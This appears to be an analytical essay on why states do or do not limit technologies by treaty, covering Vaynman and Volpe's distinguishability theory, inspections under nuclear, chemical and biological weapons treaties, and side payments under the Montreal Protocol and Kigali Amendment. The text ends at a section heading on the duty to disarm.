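Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. They identified 24 technologies, some of which changed so much over time that they count more than once, for a total of 29 episodes. To make sure they hadn't missed any technology that states had limited, they checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

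The study leaves out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as semiconductors, electricity and railways. None is under a treaty, but states have had little reason to limit them. Most would have fallen in the dead zone, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

| | Episodes | Technologies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; space systems before 1970 | Agreements on both |
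| Hard to distinguish, widespread | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology since 1953; space systems since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemicals; biotechnology before 1953; long-range rockets before 1970; hypersonic vehicles; early firearms | Agreements on the first three |
| Easy to distinguish, widespread | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles, machine guns, explosives and others | Agreements on many, with few or no inspections |

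The dead zone has the worst record, as predicted. In the largest group, the agreements also took the expected form. Eight of them, including the naval treaties between the wars, had no cooperative monitoring. Others restricted the inspectors. The Korean armistice let them count weapons only at certain ports of entry, and the Egypt-Israel peace treaty let them do so only in certain zones. Three cases in this group (airships, railway guns and torpedoes) provide little evidence either way, because the victors in a war imposed the limits on the losers.

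There is much less evidence that niche, easily distinguished technologies have the best prospects for treaty restraint. It consists of two episodes, both from the US-Soviet rivalry.

Cyber weapons show how hard it is to restrict a technology whose military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) describes how the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, tried to do so in 2013. It added software for breaking into computer networks to its control list, partly to keep it from governments that spy on their own citizens. The wording also covered tools that companies use to monitor and patch their own systems, and it threatened schemes that pay researchers abroad to report security flaws. Companies objected fiercely, and the United States went back to renegotiate.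 The members eventually agreed on revised controls, but these apply only to exports and leave governments free to own and use such software.

### How long-range rockets became easier to limit

The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit missile launchers in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attributed this reversal mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe later pointed to a change in the rockets.

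In the early 1960s the same rockets carried warheads and spacecraft. A modified R-7 missile had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and modified Atlas missiles put the early American Mercury capsules into orbit. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". A freeze on missiles alone would have let either side keep building them by calling them space rockets.

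The American proposal therefore asked for extensive access, and the Soviet Union refused it. Each side would have declared the factories that made space rockets, shared its production plans and announced every launch. Observers would have inspected each rocket before it flew. Each side would also have had to explain the purpose of each rocket, so that it could not stockpile them and convert them into missiles later.

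By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had diverged. Space rockets had become larger, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known launch pads after days of preparation. Missiles sat in hardened silos in remote places, and later on mobile launchers, and most came to use solid fuel so that crews could fire them at short notice. American intelligence easily told the two apart in a 1971 estimate. In the SALT talks, the United States stopped asking for inspections. Later treaties provided for inspections of missile bases but did not need them at space launch sites.

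This fits the theory well. But as the rockets changed between 1964 and 1972, the Soviet Union also largely caught up in numbers.

Vaynman and Volpe distinguish their explanation from the satellite explanation by noting that the 1971 estimate describes differences between the rockets, not better cameras. But a difference in how armies deploy their missiles helps only a state that can see it, and the United States could see Soviet silos because of its satellites. SALT I seems more likely to have needed both the differences and the satellites than only one of them.

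Space rockets and long-range missiles could also become more alike again. In 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuelled rocket for launching satellites, and both Iran and China have used mobile launchers for space rockets. For now, turning a space rocket into a long-range missile would take considerable work, and observers have been able to tell the two kinds of launch apart.

### Why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed

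Military and civilian satellites were fairly easy to tell apart in the 1960s, because each satellite did only a few things and its orbit often revealed what they were. Spy satellites, for example, flew over the poles so that the Earth turned beneath them and brought new territory into view. In 1969 an American analyst concluded that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information.

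The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit without requiring inspections. American officials believed they could detect any breach large enough to matter. They also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, because missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively than orbital weapons would. Some worried that if Washington asked to inspect Soviet launches, Moscow would ask to inspect American spy satellite launches.

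During the 1970s, spacecraft became much better at approaching and docking with other objects in orbit. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the planned Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons.

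By then inspections would also have exposed far more than in 1967. Armed forces were starting to rely on satellites for navigation, targeting and conventional operations, and companies were beginning to sell satellite services. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that giving the Soviets access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" to sensitive information. Talks failed in 1978–79 and again in 1987–89, and the United States turned down several Soviet proposals in between.

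The timing is the best evidence for the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. They agreed on elaborate inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range missiles in 1991, but they still could not agree on space weapons. Hostility between them cannot explain why they could limit nuclear weapons but not space weapons.

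The Reagan administration's 1984 report may have stressed the problems of verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons because the administration wanted to keep the option of building them. At Reykjavik, Reagan refused to confine his missile shield to the laboratory. The shield would have used similar technology, since a laser in orbit that can destroy a missile can also destroy a satellite. The report is therefore not very strong evidence that a ban would be hard to verify. The Carter administration's records are more convincing, because its officials were preparing to seek a ban and still concluded in private in 1977 that verifying one would be extremely difficult.

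For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do rather than what they own. One such restriction is the promise the United States made in April 2022 not to test missiles by destroying satellites. Dozens of countries have since made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. Tracking stations can detect the debris from such a test, so checking compliance doesn't require inspecting spacecraft. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

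### Why inspectors visit reactors and chemical plants but not biology laboratories

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all depend on technology that is hard to distinguish from civilian technology. International inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

| | Easy to distinguish? | Military use | Civilian use | Routine inspections |
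|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No | Niche | Niche | Yes |
| Chemical | No | Niche | Widespread | Yes |
| Biological (since 1953) | No | Niche | Widespread | No |

#### Nuclear safeguards

A country that builds reactors and the plants that supply them has done much of the work of building a bomb. An American official said in 1967 that the United States could often find another country's nuclear plants on its own, but could rarely tell what was happening inside without an inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, which matters a great deal to many developing states. It does require members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the material stays in peaceful use.

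Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept safeguards because nuclear technology is isolated enough that an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or troops. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also thought that if inspections convinced Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, Moscow would have less reason to attack. To ease the commercial worry, President Johnson offered to place American civilian nuclear plants under inspection too.

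After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had hidden from IAEA inspectors, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives it more information and wider access in the states that accept it. The protocol still focuses on nuclear sites and does not open ordinary military bases to inspection.

Safeguards have not caught every violation. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The IAEA confirmed the violations, but it can only report a state to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment.

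Inspections are also riskier for a state whose enemies want to bomb its nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. West Germany had reason to think that openness made it safer, but Iran's leaders no longer seemed to believe the same of Iran.

#### Chemical inspections

Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common ingredient of antifreeze, are both colourless liquids with no smell. Many chemical plants can make a wide range of products, and some can quickly switch to making weapons. However, armies mostly confined chemical weapons to specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies almost every part of the economy.

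Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, and Western states insisted on mandatory inspections. After the Soviet Union accepted these in 1987, negotiators turned to the thousands of civilian factories. Governments worried that inspections would expose military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and companies worried about exposing their formulas and processes.

The negotiators eased these worries by introducing "managed access", which lets inspectors enter any site but allows the host to lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. They also let the chemical industry help write the procedures. Chemical companies already dealt with government inspectors at home because so many of their products are toxic. By the 1990s, much of their technology was also old and widely known, so a competitor would learn little from seeing it.

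The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists by how much peaceful use they have. Sarin is on the strictest list, while phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics, is on the loosest. The convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which can begin at about twelve hours' notice and which the accused state has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

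Inspectors cannot eliminate a chemical that is also needed for civilian use. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. Investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on rebel-held towns. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021.

#### The biological weapons ban

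The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no organisation like the two above. Its drafters left out verification because it would have required visits that the Soviet Union was sure to reject. The United States, which had just given up its own germ weapons, did not insist on verification because it assumed the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

This was a serious misjudgement. The secret Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, the first of them in 1989. As Wasil and colleagues note, the convention relied on states to report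 on themselves and failed to detect any of this.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate an inspection protocol in 1995. The biotechnology industry, unlike the chemical industry, strongly opposed it because foreign inspectors might see research that companies depended on and had not yet published or patented. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would put trade secrets and its own research on defence against germ weapons at risk, and would still not catch a country determined to cheat. By then, laboratories, breweries and drug companies almost everywhere had equipment for growing microbes. The negotiations collapsed and have not resumed in that form.

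In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification among the group's topics. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as risks from artificial intelligence. This would mean checking even more laboratories and companies doing legitimate work.

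### How much do the two properties explain?

Chemical and biological technology are difficult for the theory because they have identical ratings in the table above, yet Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals among the niche technologies and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to worry most about military secrets and almost as much about commercial ones. They judge which concern mattered more in each case by how the negotiations went.

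Their account of those negotiations is convincing, but no one in 1980 could have predicted from the ratings alone which of the two treaties would get inspectors. The explanation depends mostly on how old each industry was, how used it was to regulation, and how hard it lobbied. Commercial secrets may not fully explain the outcome either, since the US government had already opposed stronger checks in 1991, mainly to protect its biodefence programme, which is a military concern.

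The dates also pose a problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe move biotechnology into the dead zone in 1953, when scientists worked out the structure of DNA. But they write that its civilian uses expanded dramatically only after genetic engineering became possible in 1973, a year after the convention opened for signature. The theory predicts a treaty with intrusive inspections if 1973 is the better date, since biotechnology was then still a niche technology when states signed, but it predicts that a treaty was very unlikely if 1953 is right. States agreed on a treaty without inspections, which fits neither prediction well, although Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as moderate support for the theory.

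Some of the predictions are loose enough to fit several outcomes. Among niche technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe count the nuclear safeguards as strong support, but also the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had no inspections. They rated the technologies themselves, and their instructions let the coder judge how much weight to give each attribute. They also knew the outcomes when they decided where each period began and ended. They did publish the instructions and case histories, so others can check their decisions. A stronger test would have the technologies rated by people who do not know which treaties succeeded.

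The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where peaceful use ends. In this view, governments draw the line through political, legal and technical negotiation rather than finding it in the technology, and they choose the rules they can agree on over the ones that would be hardest to evade.

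William Foster, the chief American negotiator of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted that it was not possible to write a comprehensive definition of what the treaty prohibited. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of dual-use nuclear technology. These governments changed where they drew the line between civilian and military use, even though plutonium was no easier or harder to recognise than before.

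Governments can make military equipment easier to recognise if they want a treaty badly enough, because deployment is one of the four attributes of distinguishability and they choose how to deploy their weapons. SALT II required visible differences between bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles and similar aircraft that did not. An agreement on armed drones could work similarly, as long as secretly converting an unmarked drone to carry weapons took long enough for others to notice. The properties of a technology still limit what negotiators can do, since a vial of anthrax is easy to hide however a treaty is worded.

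## What developing states gain and lose

Even when negotiators can tell military use from civilian use, the same rule burdens some states more than others. In the late 1980s, a ban on CFCs meant that Americans would need a new coolant for refrigerators they already had, but it could also raise the price of a refrigerator for the many Chinese families who had yet to buy their first.

Some developing states have been among the hardest to bring into a treaty, even though a state without a technology gives up only a prospective benefit. This is partly because they can see the technology working elsewhere and have little doubt about what it would do for them. In the earlier example of a technology ten years away, removing the doubt would triple the value of the prospective benefit.

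Restraint can also preserve the lead of the states that developed a technology first, or leave a weak state exposed to a stronger neighbour. But it can help a poor state by protecting it from a weapon it could never afford.

### Three complaints

Developing states' objections to treaties usually combine complaints about unequal rights, lost development and the lack of a voice.

A treaty creates unequal rights when it lets some members keep what it forbids to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this openly by recognising only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-armed.

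A rule that is the same for every country can still harm development. In 1987 the developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people and used 88 percent of its CFCs. They had already become rich with the help of cheap refrigeration, and a uniform ban would have stopped others from doing the same.

Developing states complain that they have too little say in writing the rules. For example, the groups that control nuclear, chemical and biological exports are made up of exporting countries that choose their own members.

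Money can compensate a government for lost development, but it does much less to satisfy one that objects to having fewer rights than its neighbour. Governments tend to raise these complaints together, so negotiators can easily mistake one for another and offer the wrong remedy.

### When a side payment is enough

A side payment is money, technology or extra time that makes joining an agreement worthwhile for a state. Suppose switching to a safer chemical would cost a developing state $100 million and its people would gain $20 million from cleaner air. The state would lose $80 million overall, so it refuses. If richer countries would gain $300 million from the switch, any payment from them between $80 million and $300 million would leave both sides better off.

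The rich countries can lower the price by threatening to stop trading with states that stay out. If the loss of trade would cost the state $30 million, a payment of $50 million is enough. They can also give the state more time to switch. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of all the costs and gains of switching to about 61 percent of what it would be without the delay.

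| Terms offered | Payment needed ($ million) | Gain to richer countries before paying ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 80 | 300 |
| Switch now, with trade threat | 50 | 300 |
| Switch in ten years | 49 | 184 |
| Switch in ten years, with trade threat | 19 | 184 |

In this example, the delay saves the richer countries $31 million in payments but loses them $116 million in benefits. Governments still like to offer delays because no parliament has to approve spending for them.

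The example leaves out two difficulties. Each rich country would prefer the others to pay, and a developing state has reason to exaggerate its costs or pretend that it would not join without payment.

### What the Montreal Protocol offered

The 1987 Montreal Protocol mainly offered developing countries more time to comply. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years and increase their use in the meantime. It also promised help with new technology, but Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that many of these countries thought the promise worth little. The grace period endangered the ozone layer. By one projection, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level without any of them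 breaking the rules.

Members set up the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London in June 1990. It pays the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. A government must justify each project, which limits how far it can inflate its demands. Developed and developing countries hold seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority in both groups. This partly addresses the complaint that developing countries lack a voice.

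The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1 January 1990, and the original text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* barred developing members from exporting the chemicals to them from 1993. Later limits covered products such as refrigerators. These restrictions became a greater threat to non-members as more countries joined. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the 60 members made and used more than 90 percent of the chemicals, so a country that stayed out could soon trade with less than a tenth of the market.

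The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93. From 1994 to 2023, its three-year budgets ranged from $450 million to $573 million. They rose to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the fund. *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. The fund has helped 144 countries.

### How China and India came to join

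China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used few CFCs, but they had more than a third of the world's people and were building a CFC industry. By 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four. A Chinese official acknowledged that his country would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said China would keep producing CFCs. At a conference in London that year, China proposed an international fund and wanted developing countries to receive the more expensive substitutes for free.

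Donors aimed the money at China and India. Britain offered the new fund at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. The whole fund could grow from $160 million to $240 million on similar terms. On the last two days of the 1990 meeting, China and then India announced that they meant to join (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990).

India had not signed at that point, although Pfluger says it had. In August its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the country was still outside the treaty. She added that joining would cost the government nothing, because the fund was to meet the extra costs of switching, but that manufacturers and users might face some costs (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

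China had more reasons than India to agree. Its refrigerator makers wanted to keep selling abroad, its scientists had pressed for action, and its environment agency stood to gain staff and influence by managing the fund's projects. In India, about two thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that the government could not easily find, and few of them exported. Indian officials also feared that the country would depend on foreign companies for substitutes that would themselves be obsolete within decades. They therefore pressed for the technology as well as the money, and the amended treaty required members to take every practicable step to supply the technology on fair terms.

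Pfluger concludes that side payments were the dominant factor for both countries and the threat to trade was secondary. The timing supports this, since both countries refused until the fund existed. But the import ban had begun only six months before the London meeting, so the payment and the threat arrived almost together, and their effects are difficult to separate.

Not every developing country needed to be paid to join. About twenty, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya, had already done so before the London meeting created the fund. One of them complained at the meeting that its CFC quota was forcing it to turn investors away. The countries that held out had far more bargaining power, and the fund they obtained then paid the early members too.

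The payments fell far short of India's own estimate of its costs. An article in Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion, when the fund had approved about $24 million over four years. India stayed in the treaty anyway. The estimate may have been too high, or the prospect of losing trade may have outweighed the costs the fund didn't cover.

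### Kigali and the smaller budget for 2027

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. India long refused to negotiate about them. According to Sethi's *Refrigerant gases, climate change and India*, the country argued that the alternatives were either expensive because of patents or not yet proven safe. India dropped its opposition to talks after Prime Minister Narendra Modi reached an understanding with President Barack Obama. In October 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too.

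The Kigali Amendment repeated the old method, with more than one grace period.

| Members | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

China and India had negotiated together on ozone since the 1980s, but they split at Kigali. A single schedule for developing countries no longer suited them both, and India held out for a later start.

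By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Production and use of HFCs in developing countries began to fall in 2023, before their first limits took effect. This early fall is encouraging, though India and the others in its group do not yet face any limits.

In 2026, members argued over the budget for 2027–29. A technical panel first estimated developing countries' needs at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. At talks in July, Australia and the United States replied that the previous budget had far exceeded those needs, while China, Indonesia and Türkiye wanted donors to pay what the panel recommended (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The panel later lowered its range to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). In November, members settled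 on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat announced that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is left over from earlier budgets.

The budget covers 41 to 57 percent of what the panel thought necessary. The large sum left over partly supports the donors' argument. But small island states point out that even a country that uses very little coolant must train technicians and customs officers, and they doubt the estimates allow enough for this.

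Members still threaten to restrict trade. In 2025 they suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, by forbidding trade with North Korea in HCFCs, another group of CFC substitutes.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower had already proposed that the nuclear powers share their civilian technology through an international agency. The United States then supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries, and the agency he had proposed, the IAEA, opened in 1957.

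Article IV of the 1968 treaty made this policy part of a bargain. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members to help others develop it if they can, with particular regard for developing areas. Mexico had pressed for the duty to help. But unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, Article IV sets no amount and has no budget.

From the 1970s the exporters also agreed, first in the Zangger Committee and then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which items to sell only under safeguards and which to withhold. Developing members have complained ever since that the treaty promises them the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology, while a group outside the treaty decides what they may buy. The exporters answer that a right to use nuclear energy does not oblige anyone to sell every technology involved, especially the plants that can make material for bombs.

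Both sides have a point, because a treaty may offer states much the same technology that it is meant to restrain. A converted refrigerator factory does not help a country make CFCs in secret, but a reactor programme trains the people a weapons programme would need. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely gone on to build the bomb, partly because such programmes attract attention and rely on supplies that outsiders can cut off.

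| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | The same or similar in the end, on different dates | Different for five states until they disarm |
| Payment | A fund for agreed extra costs | Civilian nuclear help, with no set amount |
| Control of supply | The treaty bans trade with outsiders | Exporters decide in separate groups |
| Seats | Half the fund's committee for developing countries | 13 of 35 IAEA board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, the other 22 by election |

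#### India's objection

India objected mainly to the first row of this table. It had helped shape the negotiations, and in 1965 it argued for a balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. Its negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that countries without the bomb could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not in peaceful nuclear development. India refused to sign the treaty in 1968 and has not joined since.

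India had a strong military reason to keep its nuclear options open, because China had fought a border war with it in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. No number of reactors would have made up for giving up those options. But India later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for everyone, and destroyed its own stockpile under inspection. This suggests that the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also mattered to India, though chemical weapons were worth far less to it than the bomb.

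The suppliers' export controls have also proved less firm than the ozone treaty's trade ban. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants. India gained access to civilian technology while keeping its weapons, so states that had given up the bomb to get the same access had reason to question what they had gained.

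#### Was it a bargain at all?

In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman described the treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argued that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of the bomb and could do so more easily together, by offering benefits to states that would accept them and pressuring those that would not. The treaty's history partly supports this view. In August 1967 the rivals put forward identical drafts, and in the 1970s Washington pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear work by threatening to withdraw its support.

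Collusion is a better explanation for the superpowers' cooperation than for nearly every other state's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members never had a nuclear weapons programme, and only about thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, so neither threats nor the offer of reactors can have mattered much to the rest. Many probably wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. Latin American states had agreed on their own nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature.

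### Promises to share biology and chemistry

The biological and chemical weapons treaties contain similar clauses. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty should not hamper members' economic and technological development. Wasil and colleagues see such sharing as a reason for states to take part, and note that the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry in member states.

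These clauses have caused as much argument as goodwill. Iran, Cuba and others say the Australia Group's export controls violate them. The group's members say the controls fulfil another duty under the same treaties, the duty not to help anyone make weapons. In 1992, to ease the last stage of the chemical weapons negotiations, the group promised to review its controls with the aim of lifting them for treaty members that fully complied, but it kept the controls in place. India, long a critic of such groups, joined this one in 2018, which gave it a say in the rules but did not change them for other countries.

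The Chemical Weapons Convention also borrowed from the ozone treaty by barring its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000. The prospect of this ban influenced at least one rich country, the United States. American chemical companies warned in 1997 that staying out might cost them $600 million a year in sales, and they helped persuade the Senate to ratify.

### When developing states want the ban

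The landmine treaty reversed the usual roles, with developing states pushing for the ban. The UN estimated in the 1990s that a mine cost as little as $3 to make and up to $1,000 to remove. Most of the farmers and children who stepped on mines lived in countries such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. African governments backed a total ban at a conference near Johannesburg in May 1997, and a South African diplomat, Jacob Selebi, chaired the final negotiations in Oslo that September.

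Countries still gave money under the landmine treaty, which asks members that can afford it to help others clear mines and treat the wounded. This aid repairs damage, whereas the ozone fund pays countries for giving up something useful.

A government's support for the ban depended more on what it expected from its neighbours than on its income, as with Finland and Norway. India and Pakistan, which lay mines along their common border, stayed out, as did both Koreas and Myanmar. Egypt, which has millions of mines left over from the Second World War, also refused to join, partly because the treaty did not oblige the countries that had laid those mines to clear them.

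Poorer states have also led efforts against weapons they do not own. Treaties now keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia, the South Pacific and Central Asia, and in 2023 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. States without a weapon can write a ban quickly because they agree on it. But they have few ways to pay or threaten the states that do have it, so those states often do not join.

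### Would the Montreal method work at a higher price?

Governments that praise the Montreal Protocol often hope to repeat it for climate change. But at the London meeting in 1990, one major contributor, which the official record does not name, accepted the protocol's fund for developing countries on condition that nobody treat it as a precedent.

In the example above, the rich countries gained $300 million from a switch that cost $100 million. The American estimates for the Kyoto and Montreal protocols put the cost of limiting fossil fuels at about 15 times that of limiting CFCs. If the switch costs $1.5 billion and nothing else changes, the state needs a payment of $1.45 billion even with the trade threat. That is nearly five times what the rich countries stand to gain, so no deal is possible.

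However, the harm from climate change is also much larger, so a deal may well be possible in principle. The economists Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis estimated in 2022 that replacing the world's coal with renewable energy would bring a net gain of about $78 trillion, after paying for new power plants and compensating coal companies. Their figure depends heavily on how they value the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, but it suggests the gain is large enough to share.

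Raising the money would still be very hard. The Multilateral Fund has paid out an average of about $110 million a year. In 2024 governments set a climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, more than 2,500 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the goal includes loans and private money and covers flood defences as well as clean energy. But voters will argue about contributions to the climate goal, whereas a parliament may hardly notice its share of the Multilateral Fund. Donors are already cutting back, and *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein 2026) reports that Germany missed its own €6 billion target for 2025.

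In 2021, several rich governments offered South Africa $8.5 billion, mostly in loans, to help it move away from coal. This is the closest thing to a Montreal-style deal on coal. In its own plan, South Africa estimated the cost of its energy transition at about $98 billion over five years. The offer covered less than a tenth of that, whereas the ozone fund could cover most of the cost of converting a factory.

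Trade threats are also harder to use against fossil fuels than against CFCs. Customs officers can turn back a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them, but almost all traded goods are made using fossil fuels at some stage. In 2026 the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports, such as steel and cement. India and China call the charge unfair to developing countries, which revives the complaint about lost development.

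Pfluger adds that the ozone problem was unusually simple to settle. Buyers did not care which coolant their refrigerator contained as long as it worked, and every country would eventually stop using CFCs. But countries will keep burning some fuel for decades, so they have to argue about who may burn how much in the meantime. India and others say that those who burned the most should stop first. The 1992 climate convention accepted part of this claim in the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 talks in Antalya, Turkey, repeats the phrase. Countries still have not settled who should do what, and the talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

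The Kigali Amendment is the best comparison, because HFCs and carbon dioxide both warm the climate and many of the same governments negotiate about both. Developing countries accepted binding limits on HFCs in exchange for more time and fairly modest funding. Substitutes already existed for many uses, so the Montreal Protocol's fund only had to pay the extra cost of switching. Nobody has yet offered developing countries enough money or cheap enough substitutes to win a similar limit on coal and oil.

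## Do powerful states keep their own promises?

In both the nuclear and the climate talks, weaker states accepted limits partly in return for things that stronger states would do later. Whether that is a good trade depends on credibility, the degree to which other states have reason to believe that a state will keep its side of a bargain. People use the word for three different things:

- The power to bind future governments: a president may sincerely make a promise that the next president drops.
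- A record of keeping promises: other states look at what a government did with its earlier commitments.
- Consistency between what a state asks and what it does: a nuclear power that tells others to do without the bomb may look hypocritical even if it has broken no promise.

A common argument holds that weaker states accept treaty restraint in return for promises from powerful states, which then break them. On this argument, other states come to trust the powerful states less, and restraint weakens as they leave treaties, refuse new ones or stop helping to enforce the old ones.

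Suppose a weak state loses 10 by accepting restraint. A powerful state promises it a benefit worth 8, which the weak state expects to receive with probability *p*. Restraint also brings benefits worth *S* that do not depend on the promise, such as neighbours who hold back too. The weak state accepts if *S* + 8*p* is at least 10. If *S* is 4, it accepts only when *p* is at least 0.75, so a loss of trust can end the deal. If *S* is 12, it accepts even if it is certain the promise is empty. Much of the disagreement about broken promises is about how large these other benefits are.

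### The duty to disarm

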